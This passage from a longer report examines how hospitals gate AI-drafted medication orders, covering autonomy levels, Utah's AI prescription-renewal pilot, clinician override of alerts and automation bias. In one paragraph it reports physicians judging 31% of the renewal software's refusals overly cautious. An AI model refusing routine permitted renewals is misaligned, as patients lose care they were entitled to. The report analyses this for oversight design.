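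Clinicians let the referral stand for 265 of 296 patients, but only 166 of those patients agreed to a visit. Of all 296 patients, 43.9% completed a visit, compared with 8.3% in the clinics without the default. Chemotherapy and similar treatment in the last two weeks of life fell from 16.1% to 6.5% of the patients who died, but patients' reported quality of life did not improve.

Silence was fairly safe in both trials because the patient could still refuse. Parikh and colleagues also had a person check the algorithm's work before the clinician's 48 hours began. Few drug orders on a ward have these protections. A confused or sedated patient can't object to an injection, and the pharmacist and nurse check the order assuming a physician wanted it. The trials support opt-out orders for referrals, but they don't show that silence is safe for drugs.

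A hospital can also require clinicians to choose an option without favouring one. *A Pragmatic Trial of an Active Choice Nudge* (2023) is the registration of a six-hospital trial in which the EHR prompts clinicians to choose between providing palliative care themselves and calling in specialists. A gate like this gives a clearer record of what the clinician decided, but it interrupts them for every patient.

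### Matching the gate to the order

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) suggests sorting an agent's actions by how much damage a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. Software blocks the most dangerous actions, allows the low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. This scheme is for AI agents in general, and a hospital also needs to consider urgency, because a late drug can injure a patient as badly as a wrong one. *CAREAgent* (2026), a system that drafts clinical orders, has six priority levels, each with a response time, based on scores for urgency, impact, safety margin and effort. A language model assigned those scores, so clinicians would need to check them before using them to decide which orders can wait.

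The severity of a possible mistake should determine who approves the order and whether a second person is needed. The reversibility of the effect on the patient should determine whether silence can ever count as approval. Urgency determines how quickly someone must answer and who receives the order if they don't.

The table applies these rules to five AI-drafted orders. The time limits are only examples, and a hospital's own physicians, nurses and pharmacists would have to set the real ones.

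| Order | Harm if wrong | Can staff reverse the effect? | Harm if late | Suitable gate | If nobody answers | Approval expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat blood test | Low: blood loss, cost, misleading results | No, but the effect is small | Usually low | Signature queue, with a warning if the last test was recent | The draft lapses, with an alert if a drug's safety depends on the test | When a newer result arrives |
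| Intravenous potassium | Very high: it can stop the heart | Only partly: a nurse can stop the infusion but not remove the dose | Moderate to high | Physician's signature, pharmacist's check and a hard stop on dose and rate | No dose; the draft goes to another physician | On a new potassium result, or after about four hours |
| Stopping an anticoagulant | High: a clot or stroke | Staff can restart it, but a clot may already have formed | High if the patient is bleeding | Physician's signature, with the reason for the drug and a restart date on screen | The drug continues, so a second physician gets an urgent call | If the bleeding or planned surgery that justified it changes |
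| Adjusting a blood-pressure infusion | High | Largely: many of these drugs wear off in minutes | Very high, within minutes | Bedside approval within limits a physician has already signed | The rate stays the same and an alarm calls a physician | Within minutes, or at the next blood-pressure reading |
| Follow-up appointment | Low | Yes, until the visit | Usually low | Opt-out order | Staff offer the patient the appointment after 48 hours | When the patient already has a suitable appointment |

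The blood test needs only a light gate, but some repeats are worth stopping. *Interventions to improve appropriateness of laboratory testing in the intensive care unit* cites a study in which clinicians tended to keep mechanically ordering a test for severe infection. *Effectiveness of minimum retesting intervals in managing repetitive laboratory testing* favours acting when the clinician requests the test, before anyone draws blood. A hard stop would be risky, though, because a patient on vancomycin may need a repeat level.

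Inaction can be risky when the draft order is to stop an anticoagulant. If software treats "no answer" as "no change", a bleeding patient may get another dose because nobody answered the draft. The same rule leaves a patient as they were when a draft to start a drug goes unanswered, so its effects differ greatly between the two cases without anyone having chosen that.

A physician can't sign every small change to the blood-pressure infusion. *ClinGuard* gives an example threshold of average arterial pressure below 65 millimetres of mercury for more than 15 minutes. An alert that waits that long is a useful backstop, but a nurse at the bedside will usually need to act sooner. Whether software could make such adjustments itself is a question of delegated authority.

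A hard stop suits orders that are dangerous, rarely urgent and easy to define. Daily orders for methotrexate tablets are an example. Patients with arthritis take the drug once a week, and taking it daily by mistake can kill them, but some cancer treatments call for daily doses. In *Targeted Medication Safety Best Practices for Hospitals* (2024), the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American safety organisation, therefore recommends a weekly default and a hard stop on daily orders until someone verifies a suitable cancer diagnosis. In the warfarin trial, the exceptions were harder to define and some patients couldn't wait.

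### An order that is both urgent and irreversible

Some orders don't fit the table because the criteria conflict. Tenecteplase, a drug that dissolves clots, can limit the damage from some strokes, but the benefit shrinks with every minute of delay. It can also cause fatal bleeding in the brain, and clinicians give it as a single injection that they can't take back. The severity and irreversibility of the harm are reasons for a strict gate with two people, but the urgency is a reason to have almost no gate.

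The hospital can still require approval but make it faster. It can name the deciding physician before the patient arrives and show them only the facts that would rule the drug out, such as bleeding on the brain scan, recent anticoagulants or very high blood pressure. If that physician doesn't answer within, say, two minutes, the draft order should go to a second named physician, and it should never take effect without approval. The approval should expire if the patient's blood pressure rises above the limit or the treatment window closes.

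The delay also depends on where the gate is placed. If only the injection has to wait for approval, a pharmacist or nurse can prepare the syringe while the physician is still looking at the scan, because the hospital can throw away an unused drug. This wastes some doses, but preparation no longer adds to the delay.

A second signature is harder to justify if the only other physician is asleep at home. A nurse or pharmacist already at the bedside could check the dose and the list of exclusions instead, but may not be able to judge the scan. Letting one clinician act alone and reviewing the case the next day works for reversible orders. Here the review would come too late to help the patient, though it could improve care for later patients.

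Hospitals have trouble with both delays and bypassed checks. The 2026 edition of ISMP's *Targeted Medication Safety Best Practices for Hospitals* lists delays in giving antidotes and rescue drugs among its persistent hazards, and also lists the use of overrides to take drugs from dispensing cabinets. A hospital that tightens the gate for emergency drugs should therefore measure both how many errors the gate catches and how long approval takes at night and at weekends. If nobody can reliably answer within minutes, the treating physician must be able to order the drug directly, without waiting for the software's draft.

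## Approving each order versus delegating authority

Hospitals delegated some treatment decisions long before AI. For example, a nurse can raise the rate of a blood-pressure infusion within limits a physician has signed, without asking the physician about each change.

Under case-by-case approval, a clinician decides on each proposed order before it takes effect. Delegated authority permits a system to carry out a defined class of actions without anyone approving each one. People still decide which drugs, doses and patients the permission covers.

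Two older practices, standing orders and nurse-run dosing protocols, look similar. A standing order is an instruction that physicians sign in advance for any patient who meets stated criteria, such as a flu vaccine for every eligible adult on a ward. A nurse-run dosing protocol starts with a decision about one patient. For example, a physician orders heparin, which slows clotting, "per protocol", and the nurse adjusts the infusion from a table after each new clotting test result. Medicare's rules for US hospitals allow both practices as long as medical, nursing and pharmacy leaders approve the text and a responsible practitioner promptly signs the order in the patient's record.

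Both practices combine a fixed rule with a licensed person who applies it. The nurse may notice that the patient's gums are bleeding and call the physician, even though nothing in the heparin table calls for it. A simple program that ran the table would keep the rule but lose the nurse's judgement. A language model that chose the rate would also remove the fixed rule, so a committee could no longer read a page to learn what the system will do.

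### The five levels of autonomy

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*) sorts clinical AI into five levels. The table applies these levels to a patient with a potassium level of 3.1.

| Level | Name | What the software does | Who authorises the potassium |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Displays the result and the trend | The physician, who writes the order |
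| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommends replacing potassium | The physician, who writes the order |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Drafts an order for 40 milliequivalents | The physician, who signs the draft |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Releases the order itself if the result, dose and kidney function are within set limits | Nobody for this case; the hospital approved the class |
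| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Keeps potassium in range for days, ordering tests and changing doses as results arrive | Nobody for this case; the hospital approved the goal and the limits |

A level applies to one action in one workflow, so a product can be at A0 for laboratory results and A2 for prescriptions. The level depends on who or what can execute the action and on whether a person authorised it in this case. Liu and Liu also record how strongly the software influences the decision, how far ahead its actions reach and how much its scope can adapt.

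Liu and Liu call the step from A1 to A2 the action-enablement boundary. At A1, a physician who takes the advice still has to choose the dose, route and rate, and may notice a problem while doing so. At A2, the software has already filled in those fields and the physician only has to sign. They therefore require explicit, informed authorisation of each case before release. Oracle's drafting agent is at A2.

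The delegation boundary lies between A2 and A3. Beyond it, the software acts without anyone approving the case at the time. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* also treats the move to delegated execution as the critical transition. In CDS Hooks, a potassium order suggested on a card is at A2, while the same order made active by a system action is at A3. An opt-out order is also at A3, because silence isn't explicit authorisation. A hospital could therefore cross the boundary by changing a setting in software it already owns.

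Liu and Liu propose two documents for hospitals that are considering delegation. An automation scope of practice, modelled on the rules about what a nurse or pharmacist may do, lists what the system may do and under what conditions. For example, it might permit oral potassium doses of up to 40 milliequivalents for adults with normal kidney function and a potassium result less than four hours old. An autonomy safety case links that permission to evidence from the site where the system runs and lists the remaining risks. If a condition fails, such as when laboratory results stop arriving, the system must withhold the action, drop to a lower level of autonomy or stop.

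The article is a viewpoint with no outcome data. Its worked examples show how to classify a system but not whether the system is safe. Liu and Liu call for independent tests of whether different people would assign the same level. They also accept that a hospital may be right to stay at A1 or A2.

### Closed-loop insulin on general wards

There is already trial evidence for one kind of delegated dosing, closed-loop insulin delivery. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, an algorithm calculates the dose and a pump delivers it. In a trial published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2018, Lia Bally and colleagues tested a fully automatic version on general wards in Britain and Switzerland. They randomised 136 adults with type 2 diabetes, 70 to the closed loop and 66 to conventional insulin injections. The algorithm set a new insulin rate about every ten minutes, and nobody had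 to enter the patient's meals.

Patients on the closed loop spent 65.8% of the time in the target range of 5.6 to 10.0 millimoles per litre, compared with 41.5% in the control group, a difference of almost six hours a day. Both groups spent a similar amount of time at very low glucose, and neither had an episode of severe hypoglycaemia, the main danger of too much insulin.

Later trials found similar benefits in other inpatients. Boughton and colleagues (2019) studied 43 people receiving nutrition by tube or drip, and reported 68.4% of time in range with the closed loop and 36.4% without it. In 45 patients having planned surgery, Herzog and colleagues (2022) reported 76.7% with the closed loop and 54.7% without it.

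All three trials were small, and their main outcome was glucose rather than infections or deaths. Seventy patients without a severe episode are also compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. (When an event doesn't occur in a group, three divided by the size of the group gives a rough upper limit for its rate.)

Closed-loop insulin is hard to place on the five-level scale. A physician orders it for a named patient, as with heparin, but doesn't approve any of the roughly 140 dose decisions a day. A person has authorised the case if "the case" means the patient, but if it means the dose, the system is at A3, and an algorithm that adapts over several days also has some features of A4. A hospital that uses the scale has to say which decision it is classifying.

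A companion proposal for AI that acts physically, *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (Liu and Liu, 2026), argues that a system's authority should depend not only on its competence but also on whether people can detect a failure, interrupt it, reverse or offset its effects, and limit its consequences. The closed-loop insulin systems in the trials do fairly well on these criteria. Readings arrive every few minutes, a nurse can stop the pump, glucose offsets excess insulin, and a maximum rate limits each error. Detection is the weak point, because if the sensor reads falsely high, the algorithm will keep giving insulin until someone checks the patient's blood.

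### Utah's prescription renewals

An outpatient pilot in Utah lacks such rapid feedback. Since January 2026, Utah residents have been able to renew prescriptions through software made by the company Doctronic. Patients choose from about 190 drugs, answer questions and pay $4, according to *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), an article in Azra Bihorac's newsletter Nonalgorithmic. The software can renew prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance.

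The parties signed the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) in October 2025, despite its title. In it, the state's licensing division agrees not to act against the company for letting software authorise prescription renewals. It makes the same promise to clinicians whose only role is to be the named prescriber and who have no contact with the patient, though patients keep their right to sue. A prescription could therefore carry the name of a physician who made no decision about it, so a name in an order's requester field doesn't prove that anyone approved that order.

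The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out a plan to relax physician review in three phases. In phase one, which is A2, a physician approves every prescription renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, a physician reviews each renewal soon after the software has issued it. In phase three, physicians check only a random sample. Both later phases are A3, because reviewing a prescription after it has gone out may limit the harm but isn't approval.

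Accounts of the thresholds conflict. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) puts phase one at 250 prescriptions in each drug class, while Healthesystems, a pharmacy-benefits company, describes it as the first 250 patients overall. Healthesystems says phase two covers the next 1,000 patients, with a review of every decision, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a review of a 10% sample. Even the stricter version of phase one can miss rare dangers. If one renewal in 1,000 were seriously unsafe, a class's first 250 would have a 78% chance of including none.

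Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one seven months after its launch. The agreement's first 12 months ended in October 2026, and it can be extended once, by up to a year. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) described the pilot on 1 December as still running under such an agreement, so the state has presumably extended it. Utah has also authorised software to issue first prescriptions for acne, but doctors must review every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026).

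In the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Doctronic has publicised a higher figure, 97%, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either the first or a second physician accepted it. The second opinion could therefore raise the score but not lower it. Both physicians worked from the information the software had gathered, so their agreement can't show whether the software had missed something.

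Physicians considered 31% of the software's refusals overly cautious, and the company told Fierce Healthcare that it could tune the system to approve more. If the company does so before phase two, the phase one results will come from a more cautious system than the one that acts alone.

Nonalgorithmic gives later figures for January to September from the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the radio station KUER. The AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests. Reviewers flagged 13 renewals over safety concerns, and two physicians disagreed with the AI in each case. If all 13 were among the completed renewals, reviewers flagged more than 2% of those completed. A physician who approves every renewal has a chance to stop such cases, but if physicians checked only a small sample, most of these renewals would go out unseen.

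### Arguments for and against delegation

Supporters of the Utah pilot argue that renewals are mostly routine, that human review of them is often cursory, that waiting harms patients, and that software can do the job at least as well. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) makes this case most carefully.

The memorandum notes that covering clinicians often approve renewals from a queue, giving each one little attention, and that most states let pharmacists dispense an emergency refill when they can't reach the prescriber. It concedes that there is little precise data on how thorough these reviews are, that the software doesn't fully replace a pharmacist's conversation with the patient, and that past records matter most in long-term illness.

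The harm from delay is harder to measure. The memorandum cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, but his figure includes patients who can't afford the drug, and faster approval won't lower its price. The pilot's evidence on whether software performs as well so far consists of agreement rates, not patient outcomes.

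The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote in April that each refill requires clinical reassessment, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused because physicians were still approving every renewal. The American College of Physicians also objects to renewals that a physician doesn't review at the time. Applied strictly, the board's view would rule out many ordinary renewals too, so it works better as a standard for good care than as a description of current practice.

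A more specific objection is that the software may lack the data it needs. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, whom Nonalgorithmic quotes, found no evidence in public documents that the software can access laboratory results or physicians' notes. A rule that refers difficult cases to a physician can't act on a kidney result the software never receives. The state's memorandum describes the drug list as excluding medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet it proposes that patients have current blood tests on file before renewing the anticoagulant apixaban. It also recommends removing the heart-rhythm drug flecainide. Even so, the office chose to encourage access to patients' records rather than require it, partly because many people have no regular doctor.

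The same researchers object that responsibility is spread among the developer, a contracted physician, the state, the pharmacy and the patient. Lawmakers can fix this by deciding in advance who is liable, and they don't need to ban delegation to do so.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the main professional body for US physicians, published a framework for AI agents in October 2026. *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework sets out four questions to guide liability and licensing. The principle in the title allows delegation but puts the burden of proof on those who want it.

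Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a policy group that favours wider autonomy. Under the bill, a state could license a company to diagnose and prescribe by AI, without human supervision of each case, before the company had proved how well its system performs. The company would hold a provisional licence for two years, and then a full one if its system did at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". If the state took longer than 90 days to decide, the company would get the provisional licence automatically on its own sworn statement. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions in 2026, and neither passed.

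Both camps therefore accept evidence as the test, and their main disagreement is over who bears the risk while that evidence is incomplete. Supporters of early licensing can fairly argue that a supervised trial doesn't show how a system performs without supervision. But a hospital can learn a lot at A2 by comparing the software's drafts with what clinicians sign and what then happens to patients, and it can require good results there before delegating more authority.

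*The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans, Porter and colleagues, 2025) proposes a middle course, in which software acts alone on cases that meet set criteria and supports a clinician on the rest. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) is more cautious. In its example, an agent tracks the clotting tests of a patient on warfarin, but a person must consent before any dose change.

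On a hospital ward, the objection about missing data is weaker because the software can usually read the patient's results, and the argument from access is weaker because a physician is close by. The stronger reason to delegate is frequency, since nobody could approve 140 insulin adjustments a day for each patient. A warfarin dose, by contrast, changes once a day at most, so approving each change takes little time. It also takes days to show its full effect, so a mistake can go unnoticed for longer.

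### What the law asks of the approver

US law deals mainly with the software the approver uses. Decision-support software for clinicians isn't a medical device if it meets four conditions, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains in guidance it revised in January 2026. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must offer recommendations to a health professional. The professional must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

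A draft potassium order could meet the last condition if it shows the result, the dosing rule and the patient's kidney function, but not if it shows only a dose and a confidence score. The FDA also regards software for time-critical decisions as a device, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for an independent review. Software that drafts tenecteplase orders during a stroke would therefore probably need FDA oversight, even though a physician signs them.

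The exemption doesn't cover software that releases orders itself, since it does more than recommend, or software that deals directly with patients, as Doctronic's does. The FDA has nevertheless signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Approvers may also have less information about predictive tools in future. Nonalgorithmic reports that from 28 December 2026, a federal rule will no longer require certified EHRs to disclose how such a tool was built and how well it performs.

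The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices that contain AI. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking), override their output and stop them. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary training, authority and support. The Act doesn't require these people to approve every case, so it could allow A3 if staff can monitor the system and intervene.

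The duty doesn't apply yet because an amendment postponed the high-risk rules, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses the Act itself lists, such as emergency triage, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Utah's draft law of 24 November is more specific about approval. It would require a licensed provider to evaluate the output for the individual patient before it takes effect, with authority to change or reject it. Nonalgorithmic lists five arrangements that wouldn't count:

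- spot checks on some of the cases
- a review that happens once the patient already has the result
- confirming only that the system ran or that a form is complete
- treating a clinician's silence as approval
- review by a clinician who is overloaded, rushed or poorly informed about the case

The draft would not count opt-out orders as review, and a signature queue might not count either if the hospital gave one physician too many draft orders. A system that acts before review could operate only under a temporary agreement like Doctronic's, and whoever controls it could face malpractice claims as a health care provider. A clinician who followed a wrong output would be presumed to have met the standard of care, unless a reasonable provider would have caught the error.

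Fear of a lawsuit may also discourage clinicians from rejecting the software's proposals. Nonalgorithmic describes a Brown University experiment in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who had missed a bleed in the brain. When no AI was involved, 56.3% sided with the patient who sued. The figure rose to 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed, but fell to 48.8% when participants also learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms.

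## How well clinicians catch errors in what they approve

A hospital that requires a clinician to sign every AI-drafted order assumes that the clinician will notice if an order is wrong. Researchers can test that assumption by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers find. Decades of hospital practice also provide evidence, because staff already approve computer-calculated doses and dismiss computer warnings.

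Even a physician who reads every draft can fall into automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, suggests that language models may make this bias more likely because fluent text can make the output seem more reliable than it is. None of the studies it identified tested this directly.

### The San Francisco overdose

In 2013, a 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic condition entered the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) children's hospital for a colonoscopy. He regularly took Septra, a brand of the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. He should have taken one tablet that evening, but a nurse gave him 38½. Robert Wachter, a physician at the university, later reconstructed the case in his book *The Digital Doctor*, with the cooperation of the hospital, the staff and the family.

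The error began when a pharmacist asked the resident physician to change her original order so that the dose would be 160 milligrams, which is one tablet. *Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT* (Salber, 2015) explains that the ordering screen defaulted to the unit the prescriber had used last, which was milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The resident typed 160, meaning the whole dose, and the EHR recorded 160 milligrams per kilogram. The mistake was hard to see because she had typed the right number. The tablet count implies that the boy weighed about 38.5 kilograms, so the order came to roughly 6,160 milligrams.

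The clinician dismissed an EHR warning that the dose was far too high. ALiEM, an education site for emergency physicians, suggests she did so because most of the alerts she had seen before were unnecessary. According to *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer on PSNet, the US government's patient-safety site, colleagues had advised her to "just ignore the alerts".

The order then went to the pharmacy for approval. *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (Seegert, 2015), an account of a talk by Wachter, reports that the pharmacist dismissed alerts too. The pharmacy had asked for 160, and the order came back with that number. The hospital's own investigation also found that this small satellite pharmacy was too busy and prone to distractions, according to a summary by the medical blogger Skeptical Scalpel (2015) in *How does a 16-year-old boy receive 38 times the normal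 dose*.

A robot counted and packed the tablets. It only had to match the number on the order, and it did. Skeptical Scalpel argues that a pharmacist counting them by hand twenty years earlier would probably have questioned the order.

The nurse already thought the dose looked like a lot when she scanned the barcode and the software confirmed that it matched the order. According to The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016), she considered asking the head nurse, who was busy, and wondered whether the boy might be in a research programme. She was also covering a ward she didn't know. The patient had a reason not to object, too, because his mother had told him he would probably have to take a lot of pills before the procedure.

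Staff discovered the error only when the boy complained of anxiety, confusion and tingling, as The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016) recounts. He then had a major seizure and stopped breathing, but survived.

If six independent gates each caught half of all wrong orders, only about one wrong order in 64 would reach a patient. But these gates were not independent. The robot and the scanner compared the tablets with the order, so neither could detect a fault in the order itself. The pharmacist and the nurse could have detected it, but each had a reason to think that someone or something else had already checked the dose. The scan made this worse because the nurse doubted whether the dose was sensible, and took its match with the record as reassurance.

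Weight-based doses remain a weak point. Swissmedic's *Patient Safety Escalation* (2024), a safety notice about an EHR, warns that the software stops a pharmacist from verifying a weight-based order if the weight is missing, but doesn't check whether the order contains a calculated dose. An AI draft with the right number but the wrong unit could pass through a hospital much as the Septra order did.

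### How often clinicians override alerts

The resident's response to the warning was typical. A 2025 review, *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, cites research in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug interaction alerts, depending on the health system, with a median of 87%. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* gives override rates above 90% for medication alerts in some cases, and describes how frequent false alarms make overriding a habit.

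Clinicians' habit of dismissing alerts is easy to understand. One academic medical centre in the 2025 review introduced a system that produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, and reviewers later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. A clinician who dismissed all 48 without reading them would have been right to dismiss about 44. The hospital withdrew and redesigned the system, reducing the number of alerts by 75%.

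An override isn't always a mistake, though. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts that appear only when a patient's genes make a common type of painkiller riskier. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%). They overrode 60% when the patient had taken such a drug before, but only about 4% when the patient had not. Clinicians seem to have been considering the patient's history rather than dismissing alerts by reflex, although the figures can't show whether they judged correctly. Other overrides do harm. PSNet summarises a study of antibiotic prescriptions in which dosing errors were associated with overridden alerts, and in many cases the overdose reached the patient and caused symptoms.

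The strength of the alert makes a large difference. At one specialist hospital, mandatory alerts intercepted 96.9% of 3,427 problem prescriptions, warnings intercepted 54.2% of 68,341, and reminders intercepted 0.99% of 52,146, according to *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*. The hospital assigned different kinds of problem to each level, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the alerts' wording or design. Even so, almost nobody is likely to act on a mild caution attached to an AI draft.

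Clinicians may learn to accept AI drafts by habit because most are probably right, just as they learn to dismiss alerts because most are wrong for the patient. Either habit is usually correct, but it lets the rare dangerous order through.

### Experiments with wrong AI advice

The clearest measurement comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion*. Each of 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct to establish trust, and made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

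| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group followed its own reading less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The radiologists judged each image on a fixed scale and could see all the evidence they needed, while a physician who approves a drug order often has to look for it on other screens. On the other hand, the radiologists knew they were in a study and no patient depended on their answer.

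Physicians showed a similar weakness with language models. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions unaided and then with a model's help, giving 736 pairs of answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The help did harm only when the physician had been right and the model was wrong. In those cases, physicians kept their correct answer 92% of the time when the model's answer had no citation that supported it, but only 35% of the time when it had one. The physicians themselves rated whether a citation supported the answer, and those who already found the answer convincing may have rated its citations more favorably, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference.

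Several randomised trials have found that wrong AI advice makes clinicians less accurate. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, cites one by Jabbour and colleagues, in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals, in which correct advice greatly improved their decisions but wrong advice pushed their accuracy well below what they achieved alone. Non-specialists and junior trainees agreed with wrong AI output more often. Junior staff also write many of a hospital's orders, so they would sign many of the AI-drafted ones.

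PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* cites an older review, from 2012, in which clinicians dropped their own correct decisions in favour of wrong computer advice 6% to 11% of the time. That is a smaller effect than in the mammogram figures, but the two aren't directly comparable because the mammogram figures also include radiologists who would have been wrong without the computer's advice.

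Some recent evidence is more encouraging. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists read cases with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and pathologists became less accurate by adopting its wrong answer in only 12 of them. They may not have caught all of the other 108 errors, since some pathologists may have been wrong with or without the AI. But pathologists look at the tissue directly, which gives them a good basis for disagreeing, and the AI's 2.3% error rate is much closer to that of a useful product than the 30% in the later part of the mammogram study.

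*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In the real-world pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those before sending them. They were evidently reading what they sent, but shortening a message or making it warmer doesn't show that a clinician would have noticed a wrong dose. A drafted order also gives the clinician less to rewrite, because it has only a handful of fields and can be approved with one click if they all look right.

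*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot that supports referrals to specialists. The researchers looked for signs that physicians were copying from the chatbot, but found no detectable difference between the notes of physicians who had its help and those who didn't, including their test orders and treatment plans. The physicians were seeing the patients themselves, and the result is evidence against wholesale copying in that setting. The researchers did not plant errors, so the trial did not directly test whether physicians would catch them.

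Intensive-care dosing most closely resembles ward orders. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, physicians assessed six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They could read the data and examine a mannequin, and an experimenter playing the nurse asked them to prescribe fluid and a drug to raise blood pressure for the next hour. Some of the AI's recommendations were safe and others were unsafe. Other doctors who tested the cases beforehand agreed with these labels 93% of the time.

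*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* notes that sepsis treatment has no gold standard to compare a dose against, so its researchers measured whether clinicians could spot unsafe recommendations instead of counting prescribing errors. Researchers can check a mammogram reading against a known answer, but specialists may disagree about whether a vasopressor dose is reasonable or reckless. Hospitals that audit their own approvals will face the same difficulty with any error subtler than a tenfold overdose. The paper also cites an earlier experiment with written cases in which AI advice significantly shifted doctors' final treatment decisions.

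These experiments covered images, diagnoses, messages and simulated doses. None tested a physician reviewing drafted ward orders with a queue to clear. The results make it unsafe to assume that an approver will catch most wrong drafts, but they don't provide a detection rate that a hospital could apply to its own potassium orders.

### What the catch rate means for a hospital

The number of wrong orders that get past review depends on how many drafts the software produces, what share of them are wrong and what share of the wrong ones the reviewers catch:

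wrong orders released = drafts × share wrong × (1 − share caught)

Suppose the software drafts 200 orders a day, 2% are wrong, and clinicians catch 60% of those. On an average day, four drafts are wrong, clinicians stop 2.4 of them, and 1.6 go through, or about 580 a year. These figures are illustrative, and the table varies them one or two at a time.

| Situation | Drafts a day | Share wrong | Share caught | Wrong orders released a day |
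|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200 | 2% | 60% | 1.6 |
| Twice the drafts, same care | 400 | 2% | 60% | 3.2 |
| Twice the drafts, hurried review | 400 | 2% | 40% | 4.8 |
| Less accurate software | 200 | 5% | 60% | 4.0 |
| Better software, same care | 200 | 1% | 60% | 0.8 |
| Better software, relaxed review | 200 | 1% | 20% | 1.6 |

The number of wrong orders released can grow faster than the workload. If drafts double and reviewers respond by reading faster, three times as many wrong orders are released. At one minute per draft, clinicians need three hours and 20 minutes to review 200 drafts and almost seven hours to review 400. A hospital that buys the software to save time may be reluctant to have clinicians spend that long on review.

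Better software helps less if clinicians trust it more and so catch fewer of its errors. In the last row, the error rate halves but the catch rate falls from 60% to 20%, so just as many errors get through. This drop is hypothetical, but the inexperienced radiologists were right only 20% of the time when the suggestion was wrong.

The catch rate can also be far lower than 60%. Vázquez-Cornejo, Morales-Ríos and colleagues studied children receiving chemotherapy at a hospital in Mexico (*Medication errors in a cohort of pediatric patients with acute lymphoblastic leukemia*) and found that staff intercepted only 3.7% of prescription errors. At that rate, an average of 3.9 of the four wrong orders in the example would go through each day. People rather than software wrote these prescriptions, and the hospital's procedures may differ from those elsewhere, but its staff were handling drugs known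 to be dangerous.

Stricter review can also delay good orders. If clinicians in the starting example also reject 5% of the 196 sound drafts, they turn away about ten good orders a day to stop 2.4 bad ones. Some of the patients affected will wait longer for treatment, the same problem that the near-hard stop on warfarin caused in Philadelphia.

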